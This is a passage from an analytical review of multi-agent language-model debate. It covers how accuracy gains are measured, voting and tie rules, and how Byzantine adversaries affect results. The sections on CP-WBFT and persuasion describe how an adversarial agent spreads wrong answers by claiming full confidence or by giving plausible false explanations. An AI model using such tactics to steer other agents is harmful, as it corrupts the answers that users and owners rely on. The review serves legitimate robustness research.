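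The method used to extract final answers from agents' replies can reverse the result. Choi and colleagues told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, and on GSM8K the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. With the extraction method from an earlier debate study, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. Some published gains from debate may therefore come from agents learning to format their replies as their neighbours do.

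### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation. They prove that, in a simple model of debate, an agent's chance of being right is a martingale, which means its expected next value equals its current value.

In the model, an agent attaches a weight to each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included. Take five identical agents with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of their five answers are right. The expected weight on the right answer becomes 6 out of 10, which is again 60%. In general, with total weight A, m answers read and a probability p of being right,

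expected new probability = (A·p + m·p) / (A + m) = p.

The agents' average accuracy stays the same, but they become more alike. If only two of the five first answers are right, every agent's chance of being right drops to 50%, and if four are right, it rises to 70%. Averaged over all possible sets of first answers, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before debate and 66.7% after one round. Choi and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it follows from their model and shows how debate can weaken a vote without making the average agent less accurate.

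Under the model, communication can also make the strong agents in a mixed group less accurate without changing the group average. Suppose three strong agents are right 80% of the time and two weak ones 30%, all five read one another, and each has a total weight of 5. After one round, the strong agents' expected accuracy falls to 70% and the weak agents' rises to 45%. The group average stays at 60%, so the gain is zero.

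The proof assumes a fixed list of possible answers and a condition on the network. Identical agents satisfy this condition if they all read one another, but Choi and colleagues show that it can fail in a line of three agents or a ring of four. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the result does not cover creative tasks, where the possible answers are unlimited and quality is a matter of degree.

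The theorem's most important assumption is that agents only count answers. An agent that counts "12" and "18" equally, whatever the reasoning behind them, cannot favour the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues' argument for measuring the gain assumes instead that a model can recognise a bad message. The theorem describes what happens when that premise fails, so it doesn't refute their argument. Experiments have to determine how often the premise fails.

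Choi and colleagues' own data only partly fit the model. Between rounds 1 and 5, the Qwen agents' average accuracy changed by about one point or less on four datasets, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. On arithmetic, single agents scored 81.4%, but the average was already down to 54.0% at round 1. If round 1 means the state after the first exchange, as it does in the paper's notation, the largest change came before accuracy levelled off.

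### Where exchange beats a vote

If agents do favour right answers, debate can do better than the model predicts. In one test, Choi and colleagues made agents keep any right answer once they had given it. Five-round debate among the Qwen agents then averaged 82.9%, six points above the vote. This method requires the answer key, so the result is only an upper reference point. Two usable variants, which pull agents towards the majority answer, raised two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76%, still just below the vote.

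Other theory allows for a real advantage. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) sets the martingale result beside a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can beat the initial vote under different assumptions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the difference between debate and a vote on the first answers into three parts:

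gain over the vote = recovered + newly right − damaged

A question is "recovered" if a minority of agents had the right answer at the start and the group reached it through debate. It is "newly right" if no agent had the right answer at first but the group reached it through debate, and "damaged" if the vote was right but the answer after debate was wrong. Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a minority has the right answer on another 14. If debate recovers seven of those 14, gets one question newly right and damages five, it beats the vote by three points.

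A majority vote can discard many correct answers. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. On 686 of them the models were still split two to one at the end, and in 175 of those splits the lone dissenter was right. Siding with the dissenter in those 175 cases would have raised accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%, but the cases are hard to recognise. When another language model decided whether to overturn the vote, it did more harm than good. A small statistical classifier, trained on how the debates had gone, was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the vote.

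Zhao and colleagues compared debate among four agents with a vote on 20 answers, with similar budgets for the two. Debate won by 74.8% to 71.6% with Qwen3-4B and by 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B. Most of the Qwen lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the Qwen lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

They also tested the counting assumption directly. They took peers' reasoning, removed every statement of the answer, and gave a model either correct reasoning or wrong reasoning of the same length. In all four combinations of model and question set, the model leaned more towards the right answer when given the correct reasoning. The model could not count answers it did not see, so it must have responded to the content of the reasoning.

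A further control applied the same final selection step to the agents' answers at different stages, and reached 76.5% on the first answers and 78.5% after three rounds. Zhao and colleagues attribute the two-point gain to interaction, but the agents had also made three more attempts, and retrying without peers might explain some of the gain. They say that their results do not show that debate is better than voting in general.

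Confidence can also make debate more accurate. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues prove that if agents give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more often right, expected accuracy rises from round to round. They trained models to report and use confidence in this way, and started each debate from more varied answers. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.9% on formal logic, compared with 54.8% for a vote and 57.1% for ordinary debate. The comparison with the vote favours debate, because the vote used five answers from the untrained model while the debate selected its five starting answers from ten. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) makes a similar case for training agents to criticise what they read.

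The proof does not hold when adversaries report false confidence, as they did against CP-WBFT, so a method that outperforms voting when all agents are honest may do worse than voting when some are Byzantine.

### Asking again without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, directly measured the effect of a second attempt. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately. They disagreed on 1,048, of which 1,040 had complete data. Each agent then answered each of these questions again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning. The conditions ran in parallel from the same first answer, so comparing them isolates what the peers added.

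| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Vote, all 4,900 questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.88% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Second attempt alone | 42.17% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Peers' answers | 44.48% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 45.87% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

By the usual subtraction, full exchange gains 8.99 points on the disputed questions. But agents gain 5.29 points just by answering again without seeing their peers' answers, which leaves 3.70 for the exchange. Part of the 5.29 may come from how the questions were selected. A question that the model usually gets right is disputed only if some agent makes a mistake, and a repeat attempt will often correct that mistake.

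Even the 3.70 points did not improve the group's output. The vote was right on 77.35% of all questions whether the agents had read one another's reasoning or had tried again without it, and the exchange used 57% more tokens. Compared with trying again, the exchange corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.59 to +0.59 points, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely here.

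The 3.70 points still matter to an owner who relies on one agent's answer. In a network without a vote, they are the fairest estimate of what communication contributed.

The size of the correction depends on the model and the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, reconsidering alone changed 12% of answers on disputed questions for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. In a separate test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when asked to "reconsider" and 8.8% when neutrally asked to answer again. Researchers therefore cannot subtract the 5.29 points as a standard correction, and need to run the second attempt with their own agents and wording.

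Hao and colleagues studied identical agents in a single exchange with no adversaries. Their result is evidence that agents can improve without communicating, but it does not show how an exchange compares with a second attempt when some agents lie.

### Voting and consensus rules

A comparison with a vote is fair only if both sides use the same rule to choose the output. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had groups of three Llama 3 8B agents discuss questions under seven rules. Four rules ended in some form of vote, and under the other three, the group adopted an answer once more than half, more than two thirds or all of the agents agreed with it.

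Voting scored an average of 13.2 percentage points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks and 2.8 points lower on knowledge tasks. The gap varied widely among the reasoning tasks. On MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, voting averaged 54.8% and consensus 28.4%, but on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, they differed by only 0.2 points. A single agent reasoning step by step scored 29.5% on MuSR, so discussion would appear to improve the score by 25 points if the agents voted and to lower it slightly if they used consensus.

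Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting keeps several lines of reasoning open, while consensus makes the agents check facts repeatedly. Voting could begin only after the third round, so groups that voted also talked for longer, averaging 3.38 rounds compared with 1.42 for groups that sought consensus.

On StrategyQA, however, adding rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, while adding agents slightly raised it, so more discussion does not explain the advantage of voting. We would expect these results if much of the advantage comes from having more answers to count.

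### SAC and its strongest members

A group can beat a vote and still be less accurate than its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams fell short of their expert by 6.3% to 41.1%, even when told which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise instead of deferring, which wasted the expert's knowledge but gave them some protection against adversarial input. The paper recommends comparing every team with its best individual member.

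The published results for SAC, in which agents score and filter their neighbours' answers, allow this comparison. The ranges cover the networks tested.

| Questions | One strong agent, alone | Strong agents after SAC | Honest agents' vote after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77–81% | 77–80% | 78–79% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 71–72% | 72.6–74.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 74–78% | 67–70% | 76.7–83.3% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% | 93% | 93.3% |
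| Commonsense170k | 83–84% | 78–82% | 76.7–83.3% |

On MATH, a vote of the six honest agents after six rounds of SAC did about as well as one strong agent answering once. The vote was two points better in MERG and about three points worse in the other two networks. On MATH-500 it was roughly five to seven points better. It was also better on AIME 2025, even though each strong agent had become less accurate, which suggests the advantage there came from counting several answers.

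Lee and colleagues report H-Majority only after the last round, so for most of these sets we don't know whether SAC improved on a vote taken before the exchange. That earlier vote can't be calculated from the agents' average accuracy, because it also depends on how much their mistakes overlap. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, voting raised Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.1% to 94.0%, so it is quite possible that an initial vote among the honest agents would have scored above 79% on MATH. In that case, the exchange would have lowered the vote's accuracy.

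HMMT-25 is an exception, because the initial vote can be worked out. The four strong agents got every problem right by themselves, and there were no weak agents. Their first answers would have won any vote by at least four to three, even if all three adversaries had backed the same wrong answer. After SAC, the honest vote's accuracy fell to 93.3%. Some of this loss might also have appeared if the agents had answered again without communicating, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

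SAC may still have protected the agents during the exchange. Under SAC, unlike under CP-WBFT, the strong agents could read an adversary's messages for six rounds and stay close to their standalone accuracy. Such protection is valuable when agents have to communicate, as in Gao's staffing task, where each agent knew only one of the facts and a vote on their uninformed first answers would have helped little. On MATH, every agent receives the whole problem, so the owner of a strong agent could have protected it equally well by leaving it disconnected.

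## Whose accuracy is averaged, and how this sets the size and sign of a gain

Zheng and colleagues defined the gain for networks whose "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that followed the protocol like the rest. Lee and colleagues kept the formula but added adversaries, whose wrong answers count towards the average although no protocol can correct them. The mix of strong and weak honest agents also affects the gain, because each group's change in accuracy is weighted by its number of agents.

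### The gain as a weighted sum

Suppose a network of n agents has s strong, w weak and b adversarial members. If ΔS, ΔW and ΔA are the changes in the average accuracy of each group, then

BFTI = (s·ΔS + w·ΔW + b·ΔA) / n.

When CP-WBFT ran on the MATH problems in the MERG network, the four strong agents fell from 79.0% to 47.5%, the two weak ones rose from 25.0% to 57.5%, and the adversary stayed at zero. The gain was therefore

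(4 × (−31.5) + 2 × 32.5 + 1 × 0) / 7 = −61 / 7 = −8.7 points.

Other choices of average give very different figures for the same run.

| Agents in the average | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| All seven | −8.7 |
| The six honest agents | −10.2 |
| Strong and weak groups, weighted equally | +0.5 |
| Strong agents only | −31.5 |
| Weak agents only | +32.5 |

An average meant to show what the protocol did for its members should leave out the adversaries, because they ignore the protocol. Including them makes sense when the question is how likely someone is to get a right answer by picking one of the seven agents at random, without knowing which ones are honest.

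Researchers in distributed machine learning, where many computers train a model together, already average over honest participants only. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) calls the goal of minimising the average error over all computers "vacuous" when some are Byzantine, and minimises the average over the honest ones instead. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) averages accuracy over honest members and reports it separately for those with zero, one and two malicious neighbours. Under some attacks, only members with a malicious neighbour seemed to lose accuracy. The same split would be useful for language-model agents in a chain or a star, where some agents are much more exposed than others.

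### How often the adversaries were right

Lee and colleagues do not report their adversaries' accuracy, but it can be calculated from the other averages. In the MATH run above, initial accuracy averaged 52.3% across the seven agents, so their accuracies add up to about 366. The four strong agents contribute 4 × 79 = 316 and the two weak ones 2 × 25 = 50, so the adversary's accuracy was about zero. The same calculation also gives about zero on Commonsense170k, AIME 2025 and HMMT-25.

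On the sets that used small open-weight models, the adversary was right more often.

| Full question set | Adversary's implied initial accuracy |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4–7% |
| OpenBookQA | 10–14% |
| RTE | about 12% |
| HellaSwag | 18–22% |
| BoolQ | 36–37% |
| MATH-500 | about 35% |

Lucky matches can explain the adversary's implied accuracy on the five sets that have a few fixed options, but not easily on MATH-500, where the answer to an unrelated maths problem would seldom be right. In the MATH-500 runs, the adversary may have sent the weak model's answer to the actual question, or the researchers may have calculated the average differently. The adversary's implied accuracy was about the same after the exchange, so it still added nothing to the gain.

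### Dilution

If the adversaries' accuracy does not change and h of the n agents are honest, the formula becomes

BFTI = (h / n) × average change among the honest agents.

On HMMT-25, four honest agents started at 100% and three adversaries at 0%, so the initial accuracy averaged over all seven was 400 / 7 = 57.1%. Under SAC, the honest agents' accuracy fell to 93.3%, a loss of 6.7 points, but the published change is 4/7 × (−6.7) = −3.8 points. Under CP-WBFT, their accuracy fell to 10%, a loss of 90 points, but the published change is −51.4 points. Both published figures are 43% smaller than the change in the honest agents because the average includes the three adversaries.

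Dilution can also reverse a trend when the number of adversaries changes, as in the test where Lee and colleagues replaced the weak agents with adversaries one at a time. The table compares the published gains for CP-WBFT with the average change among the honest agents. That average is calculated from the number of correct replies, assuming the adversaries gave none.

| Adversaries | MERG: published / honest only | Complete: published / honest only | Random: published / honest only |
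|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.4 / −12.2 | −24.8 / −28.9 | −16.2 / −18.9 |
| 2 | −16.7 / −23.3 | −21.4 / −30.0 | −21.5 / −30.0 |
| 3 | −15.3 / −26.7 | −14.7 / −25.8 | −18.6 / −32.5 |

In the MERG and random networks, the published loss shrinks when a third adversary joins, but the average honest agent loses more. Both figures improve only in the complete network.

Even the honest-only figures are not fully comparable between rows. Weak agents often gain accuracy under CP-WBFT, so a row with fewer of them can have a worse honest average even if each strong agent loses no more than in other rows.

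### Mixture

The MATH run with a gain of −8.7 shows how much the mix of honest agents matters. The table keeps the measured changes fixed at −31.5 points for a strong agent and +32.5 for a weak one, and varies only how many agents of each kind there are.

| Strong agents | Weak agents | Adversaries | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −17.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −8.7 (measured) |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | +0.4 |
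| 2 | 4 | 1 | +9.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | +18.7 |

The gain would be close to +10 if the group had four weak agents and two strong ones instead of the reverse. A reader who saw only that gain would conclude that the protocol worked well, even though each strong agent still lost 31.5 points.

This arithmetic does not predict what a different group would do. With four weak agents, every member would read more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so the changes in each group would probably differ too. The calculation does show that the sign of a gain depends partly on a choice the researcher makes before the run.

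SAC's results have the same problem. On AIME 2025 in the MERG network, its gain was −1.0 because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 78% to 68%, while the weak agents' accuracy rose from 63% to 78%, overtaking the strong agents'. Swapping the numbers of strong and weak agents would change the gain to about +6.

In the seven-agent networks of Zheng and colleagues, the single strong agent counts for one seventh of the average accuracy. If it went from getting every answer right to getting every answer wrong, the gain would fall by only 14.3 percentage points, which a modest improvement among the six weak agents could offset.

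### The ceiling on a gain

Adversaries that are never right also limit how large a gain can be. Even if every honest agent ends with every answer right, final accuracy cannot exceed the honest share of the network, so

largest possible BFTI = h / n − IAA.

| Run | Honest share | IAA | Largest possible gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, HMMT-25, 3 adversaries | 57.1% | 57.1% | 0.0 | −3.8 |
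| SAC, 30 MATH problems, complete network, 3 adversaries | 57.1% | 47.6% | +9.5 | +4.8 |
| SAC, 30 MATH problems, complete network, 1 adversary | 85.7% | 55.7% | +30.0 | +3.8 |
| CP-WBFT, hidden-level probe, complete network, no adversaries | 100% | 14.3% | +85.7 | +85.7 |

No protocol could have had a positive gain on HMMT-25, because the honest agents had no wrong answers to correct. The run could only test whether they would keep their right answers. In the hidden-level run of Zheng and colleagues, accuracy could rise by up to 85.7 points and fall by at most 14.3. This difference in the maximum possible gain is enough to make it misleading to rank −3.8 against +85.7.

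The gains in the two MATH runs are similar, at +4.8 and +3.8, but SAC achieved half of the maximum possible gain with three adversaries and about an eighth with one. Dividing the gain by the maximum possible gain removes the effect of dilution, because the honest share multiplies both numbers. But the ratio is undefined when the maximum possible gain is zero, and it still combines strong and weak agents.

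A gain also cannot be lower than −IAA, its value when every answer ends up wrong. CP-WBFT reached this minimum on AIME 2025 in the complete network, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to zero.

### RA and H-Majority

In Lee and colleagues' tests, H-Majority differs from RA only by excluding the adversaries' votes. If those votes are always wrong, excluding them cannot hurt the right answer, so H-Majority should be at least as high as RA unless ties interfere.

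In the tests with different numbers of adversaries, the largest gap between RA and H-Majority occurred under CP-WBFT, on 30 MATH problems in the MERG network. With one adversary, RA was 30% and H-Majority was 40%, a difference of three problems. The adversary claims full confidence, so honest agents may copy its answer. If three of the six honest agents copy it and the other three keep the right answer, the adversary's vote turns a three-three tie into a four-three majority for the wrong answer. H-Majority excludes the adversary's vote but still counts the votes of the three agents that copied it.

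*MADBench* (2026), a set of security tests for groups of debating agents, found a case in which the group's output was far more vulnerable than its honest agents. When three of five agents were compromised and gave the same wrong answer, the attack manipulated the group's output in 28.30% of cases, but at most 3.26% of the honest agents that were right at first switched to a wrong answer. Making honest agents more sceptical would have helped little here, because nearly all of them had already resisted.

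RA is the right measure of the group's answer in a deployed system that cannot tell which agents are honest, provided the system uses the same rule to choose that answer. H-Majority helps find the cause of a failure. If it is high and RA is low, the adversaries are probably outvoting honest agents that still hold the right answer. If both are low, a better way of counting votes may not be enough. In a network where each owner uses only their own agent's answer, neither metric measures the accuracy an owner gets.

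### Ties

On the full set of 100 MATH problems, SAC in the complete network had an RA of 80% and an H-Majority of 78%, although including the adversary should not have helped. The adversary did not supply the extra right answers, because the other six agents' replies account for all of the published final accuracy. After the last round, the four strong agents had 311 right replies and the two weak ones had 68, which makes 379 out of 700, or the published 54.1%. One right reply from the adversary would have raised this to 54.3%.

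Ties are the most likely explanation. Suppose that, on the question about the even divisors of 252, three honest agents answer 12, three answer 18 and the adversary answers 50. The right answer, 12, ties with 18 with or without the adversary's vote. If a program breaks ties at random, it may choose 12 in one count and 18 in the other. Lee and colleagues define both measures as majority votes but do not say how to break ties.

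*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes several ways to handle a tie. A system can treat it as no consensus, ask more agents until one answer leads, or choose randomly among the leading answers, which the paper calls only slightly worse than asking more agents. Each rule gives a different score. In the example above, a tie counts as a failure under the no-consensus rule, while a random choice is right half the time.

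With 30 questions, one tie can change a score by 3.3 points. On AIME 2025 in the random network, SAC's RA of 83.3% and H-Majority's 80.0% differ by one question. Giving 1/r of a point when the right answer is among r tied answers produces the expected score of a random choice without the random variation.

"Majority" can mean either more than half the votes or just the most votes. If votes split three, two and two, the largest group wins under a plurality rule but has less than half the votes. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) points out that an answer with a strict majority always has a plurality, so a plurality vote is right at least as often. Two studies could therefore report different scores for identical answers if one requires more than half the votes and the other does not.

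### An accurate vote from agents that are often wrong

After SAC on HMMT-25, average accuracy over all seven agents was 53.3%, but RA was 93.3%. When all four honest agents give the right answer, they win the vote even if the three adversaries all give the same wrong answer. Average accuracy on that question is then only 4/7, or 57.1%.

A plurality vote can succeed with even fewer correct agents. If two of seven agents correctly answer 12 and the other five give five different wrong answers, 12 wins even though the agents' average accuracy is 28.6%. If the other five all answer 18, the average accuracy is the same, but the vote selects 18.

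*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) examines how a plurality vote depends on the way wrong answers are spread. One of its cases has three voters and three possible answers, with ties broken at random. Suppose each voter is right 40% of the time, independently of the others. If all errors fall on the same wrong answer, the vote needs at least two right voters and succeeds with probability

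3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%.

If the errors are evenly divided between the two wrong answers, there is also a 21.6% chance that all three answers get one vote each. A random choice among them is then right a third of the time, which adds 7.2 points and raises the vote's accuracy to 42.4%. The vote is therefore better than a single agent in this case and worse in the other, although the agents are equally accurate in both. The entire advantage in this example comes from the tie rule, because both votes would be right 35.2% of the time if every tie counted as a failure.

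### Figures that would make two studies comparable

Researchers need to publish only a few additional figures to let readers correct for these differences:

- the number of strong, weak and adversarial agents, and the number of questions;
- the accuracy of each group before and after the exchange, including the adversaries;
- the accuracy of the group's output before and after the exchange, using the same rule both times;
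- the rule that selects the output, including how it treats ties and unreadable replies.

With each group's size and accuracy, a reader can calculate IAA, FAA and the gain, recalculate them without the adversaries or with different weights, and find the ceiling. A paper has to report the output's accuracy separately, because group averages don't determine the result of a vote. Reporting H-Majority before and after the exchange would help explain a failure, but it isn't needed to compare what users receive.

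Unreadable replies can create a gain without any change in ability. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a study of how agents change their minds in debate, scores such replies as wrong and finds that they are most common before the first exchange. Suppose an agent is right in 80% of its readable replies, but 10% of its first replies are unreadable. Its initial accuracy is 72%. If all its later replies are readable, its accuracy rises eight points only because it now follows the required format. SAC keeps an agent's previous answer when it cannot read a new one, but there is no previous answer to keep when the first reply is unreadable.

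Lee and colleagues report most of the group accuracies but leave out the adversaries' accuracy, the output before the exchange and the tie rule. Zheng and colleagues specify how the output is chosen but do not report strong and weak agents separately. Publishing every agent's first and last answers, which for seven agents and 100 questions is 1,400 answers, would provide all the accuracy figures.

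## Why a protocol can leave agents below their standalone accuracy

An answer can change in two ways that affect accuracy. It is corrected if it was wrong before the exchange and right afterwards, and spoiled if it was right before and wrong afterwards. All other answers leave accuracy where it was, so

gain = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled.

A gain of zero can mean that no answers changed or that corrections and new errors cancelled out. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o agents to reconsider disputed questions alone, 727 of 5,200 answers went from wrong to right, 452 went from right to wrong, and 744 went from one wrong answer to another. The gain was (727 − 452) / 5,200 = 5.29 percentage points, although 37% of the answers had changed. If 727 answers had gone from right to wrong instead of 452, the gain would have been zero.

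Published averages usually give only a range for how many right answers the agents changed to wrong ones and how many wrong answers they corrected. On 100 MATH problems in the MERG network, the four strong agents went from 316 right answers to 190 under CP-WBFT. They must have changed at least 126 right answers to wrong ones, and could have changed as many as 210 if they also corrected all 84 of their initial mistakes. On HMMT-25, the strong agents began with every answer right, so they had nothing to correct and the counts are exact. Assuming 30 problems, which fits the published percentages, they changed 108 of 120 right answers to wrong ones under CP-WBFT and eight under SAC.

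The identity also explains why strong agents are more likely to lose accuracy. Suppose an exchange of messages makes 5% of an agent's right answers wrong and 20% of its wrong answers right. An agent that starts at 50% accuracy loses 2.5 points and gains 10, for a net gain of 7.5. An agent that starts at 90% loses 4.5 points and gains 2, for a net loss of 2.5. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of 80%. Because both agents change their answers at the same rates, a fall in strong agents' accuracy and a rise in weak agents' accuracy do not establish that the weak agents misled the strong ones.

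A negative gain is evidence that the protocol spoiled more answers than it corrected. It doesn't show why, and the known causes need different fixes.

### A neighbour that claims full confidence

CP-WBFT has agents adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour, so a liar can easily spread a wrong answer by claiming high confidence. The question about the even divisors of 252 can illustrate this in a complete network of seven agents, with invented confidences.

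| Agents | Answer before | Reported confidence | Answer after one exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four strong | 12 | 0.9 | 50 |
| Two weak | 18 | 0.7 | 50 |
| One adversary | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |

Every honest agent has the adversary as a neighbour, and the adversary's confidence of 1.0 is the highest reported, so all six adopt its answer of 50. The adversary doesn't need an argument or even a plausible answer. No agent holds 12 any longer, so further rounds of copying cannot bring it back.

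Lee and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 match this example. In the complete network, average accuracy fell from 61.9% to 0%. In MERG, which has three fewer links, it fell to 21.0%. The missing links probably explain the difference, because an agent in the seven-member MERG network can have as few as four neighbours, and an adversary there cannot reach two of the six honest agents directly.

The published averages allow a test of this explanation. Suppose that one strong and one weak agent had no link to the adversary and finished with accuracy y, while the other three strong agents and the other weak one finished with accuracy x. If S and W are the final averages of the strong and weak groups, then

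S = (3x + y) / 4 and W = (x + y) / 2,

which gives x = 2S − W and y = 3W − 2S. If the four linked agents also hold the same answer, they decide the honest agents' vote, so H-Majority should equal x. The unlinked agents should finish near the strong model's standalone accuracy, because the best answer they can see comes from a strong agent.

| Questions, CP-WBFT in MERG | Linked agents, x | H-Majority | Unlinked agents, y | Strong agents alone |
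|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 37.5% | 38.0% | 77.5% | 79.0% |
| Commonsense170k | 26.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.3% | 74% |
| MATH-500 | 49.6% | 50.0% | 71.2% | 68.8% |
| RTE | 51.5% | 52.0% | 79.1% | 78.9% |

Both predictions hold closely on all five sets. Lee and colleagues don't report results for individual agents, so the split is an inference, but chance is unlikely to produce so many matches. In the MATH run, where the strong agents fell from 79% to 47.5%, three of them probably lost about 41 points each and the fourth lost almost nothing.

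Having fewer links does not alone protect agents. Accuracy in the random network on AIME 2025 also fell to 0%, which would happen if its adversary was linked to every other agent. On HMMT-25, MERG did no better than the complete network. Each agent in MERG is missing at most two links, so with three adversaries, every honest agent has at least one as a neighbour.

The linked agents still answered more than a third of the MATH problems correctly, although the adversary's answers were almost never right. One possible reason is that honest agents also reported a confidence of 1.0, which the adversary can match but not exceed. On AIME, this apparently never prevented a wrong answer.

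This kind of failure does not require a lying agent. Zheng and colleagues tested a star network with a weak agent in the centre and no adversary, and it lost 12.86 points on the safety questions.

### Weaker neighbours

Strong agents may also lose accuracy because they give weight to what weaker agents send. The CP-WBFT results are poor evidence for this. In the complete network on MATH, the strong agents finished at 49.5% and the weak ones at 49.0%, but their accuracies would also be this close if all the agents copied one answer, whatever its source, and an adversary was supplying false answers in this experiment.

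Groups without an adversary give a cleaner test. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which was the weakest model on every task. The agents answered 100 questions from each of three sets, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers twice. The researchers repeated this with five random seeds and compared a majority vote on the first answers with a majority vote on the last answers. The table gives the change in the vote's accuracy, in percentage points.

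| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| Three GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| One GPT, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |

Replacing one of three Llama agents with a Mistral agent roughly doubled the loss from debate on every set. The standard errors range from about one to four points, so many of the individual changes are no larger than their uncertainty. Still, debate did more harm wherever Mistral replaced a stronger agent in these rows. A less capable neighbour is not always harmful, since the group of one GPT and two Llama agents in the last row gained from debate on MMLU and GSM8K.

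These figures compare the votes before and after debate, so they don't measure an agent's loss against its standalone accuracy, which can be very different. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% on MMLU. Voting with two Mistral agents lowered that to 65.8% before any debate, and debate lowered it another 7.0 points, to 58.8%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from counting the weaker agents' votes. In the group of one Llama and two Mistral agents, debate accounted for a larger share of the shortfall, but still less than half. Llama alone scored 55.6%, the vote on the first answers scored 40.0%, and the vote after debate scored 28.0%, which is below the 34.0% that Mistral scored alone.

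### Right answers lost without an adversary

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers from round to round. Across their groups and tasks, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The loss was often worse in the second round, when some agents gave up right answers they had kept in the first. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it.

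To test whether the agents were trying to be agreeable, the researchers told them that they would receive a payoff of 1 for each right answer and 0 otherwise, and that their goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce the number of spoiled answers, and in many cases the number rose. Telling an agent to value correctness does little to help if it has come to treat the wrong answer as correct.

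Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, found a similar effect in a narrower task. Small language models used a reference answer to judge whether a student's solution to a question was correct. In the debates, three agents first judged alone, then criticised one another's verdicts until they all agreed or reached the limit of five rounds. When three copies of Qwen3-4B initially disagreed, a correct agent gave in to incorrect reasoning in 35–40% of cases.

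The group was right on 87.04% of cases, compared with 87.81% for one copy judging alone. Losing 35–40% of disagreements can lower accuracy by only 0.77 points if disagreements are rare, or if the agents settle many of the others correctly. The 35–40% figure therefore measures how vulnerable a disputed answer is, not how much debate changes overall accuracy. A mixed group of Qwen3-4B and two weaker models did worse, at 84.52%. None of the seven debating groups run with the standard length limit did as well as its strongest member alone.

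Hao and colleagues report the opposite balance between corrected and spoiled answers. They counted only agents that kept their first answer when asked again alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it. In all eight combinations of model and question set, these switches corrected at least as many answers as they spoiled, although the difference was clear only in the largest sample.

Different starting accuracies may explain part of this disagreement. Hao and colleagues examined only disputed questions, on which 36.88% of first answers were right, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. Wynn and colleagues included every question. On GSM8K, 93.2% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were right, so almost fourteen times as many answers could be spoiled as corrected. The studies also used different models and prompts, and neither establishes whether agents in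 general spoil more answers than they correct.

Persuasion also depends on whether the peer explains its answer. In a further test by Hao and colleagues, one peer gave a wrong answer, either alone or with a plausible false explanation. Adding the explanation raised the share of agents that adopted the wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0% for GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The researchers had selected questions on which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, so these rates are far higher than one should expect in an ordinary exchange. The increase is more informative than the rates themselves because it appeared in all three models.

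### Wrong majorities

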